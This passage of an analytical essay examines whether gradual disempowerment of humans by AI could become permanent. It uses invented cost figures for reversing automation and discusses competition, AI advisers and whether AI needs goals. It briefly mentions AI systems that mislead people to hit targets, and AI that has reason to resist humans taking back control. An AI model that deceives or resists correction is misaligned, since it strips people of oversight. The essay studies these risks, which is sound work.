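The best objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would still own the companies and could still vote. Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager, and parliaments could tax automated companies, ban automated police or require human judges. A society that AI had made much richer could also afford to employ people where their judgement mattered, even if machines were cheaper. The objection is strong because gradual disempowerment does not depend on machines resisting such measures.

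Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing authority to AI leads to permanent disempowerment only if people lose meaningful influence as a result and then lose every realistic way of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence. While people keep the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement, they have delegated power without losing it.

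The reply is that going back could get more expensive every year, because fewer and fewer people would know how to run what had been automated. Suppose that soon after automation, returning a country's hospitals, banks and power grid to human management would cost 2% of national income, and voters think their loss of influence is as bad as losing 1%. Five years later, the figures are 10% and 6%, and after fifteen years they are 40% and 25%. At each point, going back costs more than voters think it is worth, so they carry on. After fifteen years they would gladly pay the original 2%, but going back would now cost 40%.

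These numbers are invented, and different ones give a better result. If the country kept enough trained people and practised running things without AI, the cost of going back might stay near 2%, and voters would switch back as soon as the harm exceeded that. A government can therefore work against dependence, much as an airline makes pilots practise landing by hand. Airlines do this because regulators insist and crashes make the news, but a slow loss of influence may not produce an event that leads anyone to demand such practice.

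Competition is a harder problem. A country that slowed down alone could fall behind its neighbours, so it might need an agreement with them first. Some owners would also not want to go back, because the arrangement would suit them. In that case a few people would still control the AI, and everyone else would have lost power to them. That would be a grave political disaster, but it differs from losing control of the machines and would need different remedies.

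Optimists can add that AI might help. If every voter had an adviser that really served them, it could warn them that their influence was shrinking and help them negotiate with others in the same position. Kulveit and co-authors worry that good advice to each person doesn't solve a problem they all create together, as when every driver's navigation system finds the same short cut. That is true when people follow advice separately, but less clear when their advisers can also bargain with each other on their behalf.

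### Whether this version needs AI goals

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems had very limited goals. The AI in the delivery company only has to pursue the targets its managers set. It doesn't need a plan for the distant future or a wish to stay switched on. Even a system that only answered questions could have some of the same effect if people always followed its answers and forgot how to check them. The version in the first half of Christiano's 2019 essay requires slightly more of the AI, since its systems pursue measurable targets by whatever methods work, including misleading people.

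This makes it easier to believe that the process could start, and to some extent it already has. It is much harder to show that the loss of control would be permanent, which Carlsmith's premise on disempowerment also requires. If the machines have no reason to resist, people trying to take power back would face only cost, competition and opposition from other people, and people have overcome all three before. A society that depended completely on AI would be in far more trouble if the AI also had a reason to keep things as they were, because the AI would by then be running the companies, the police and the power grid.
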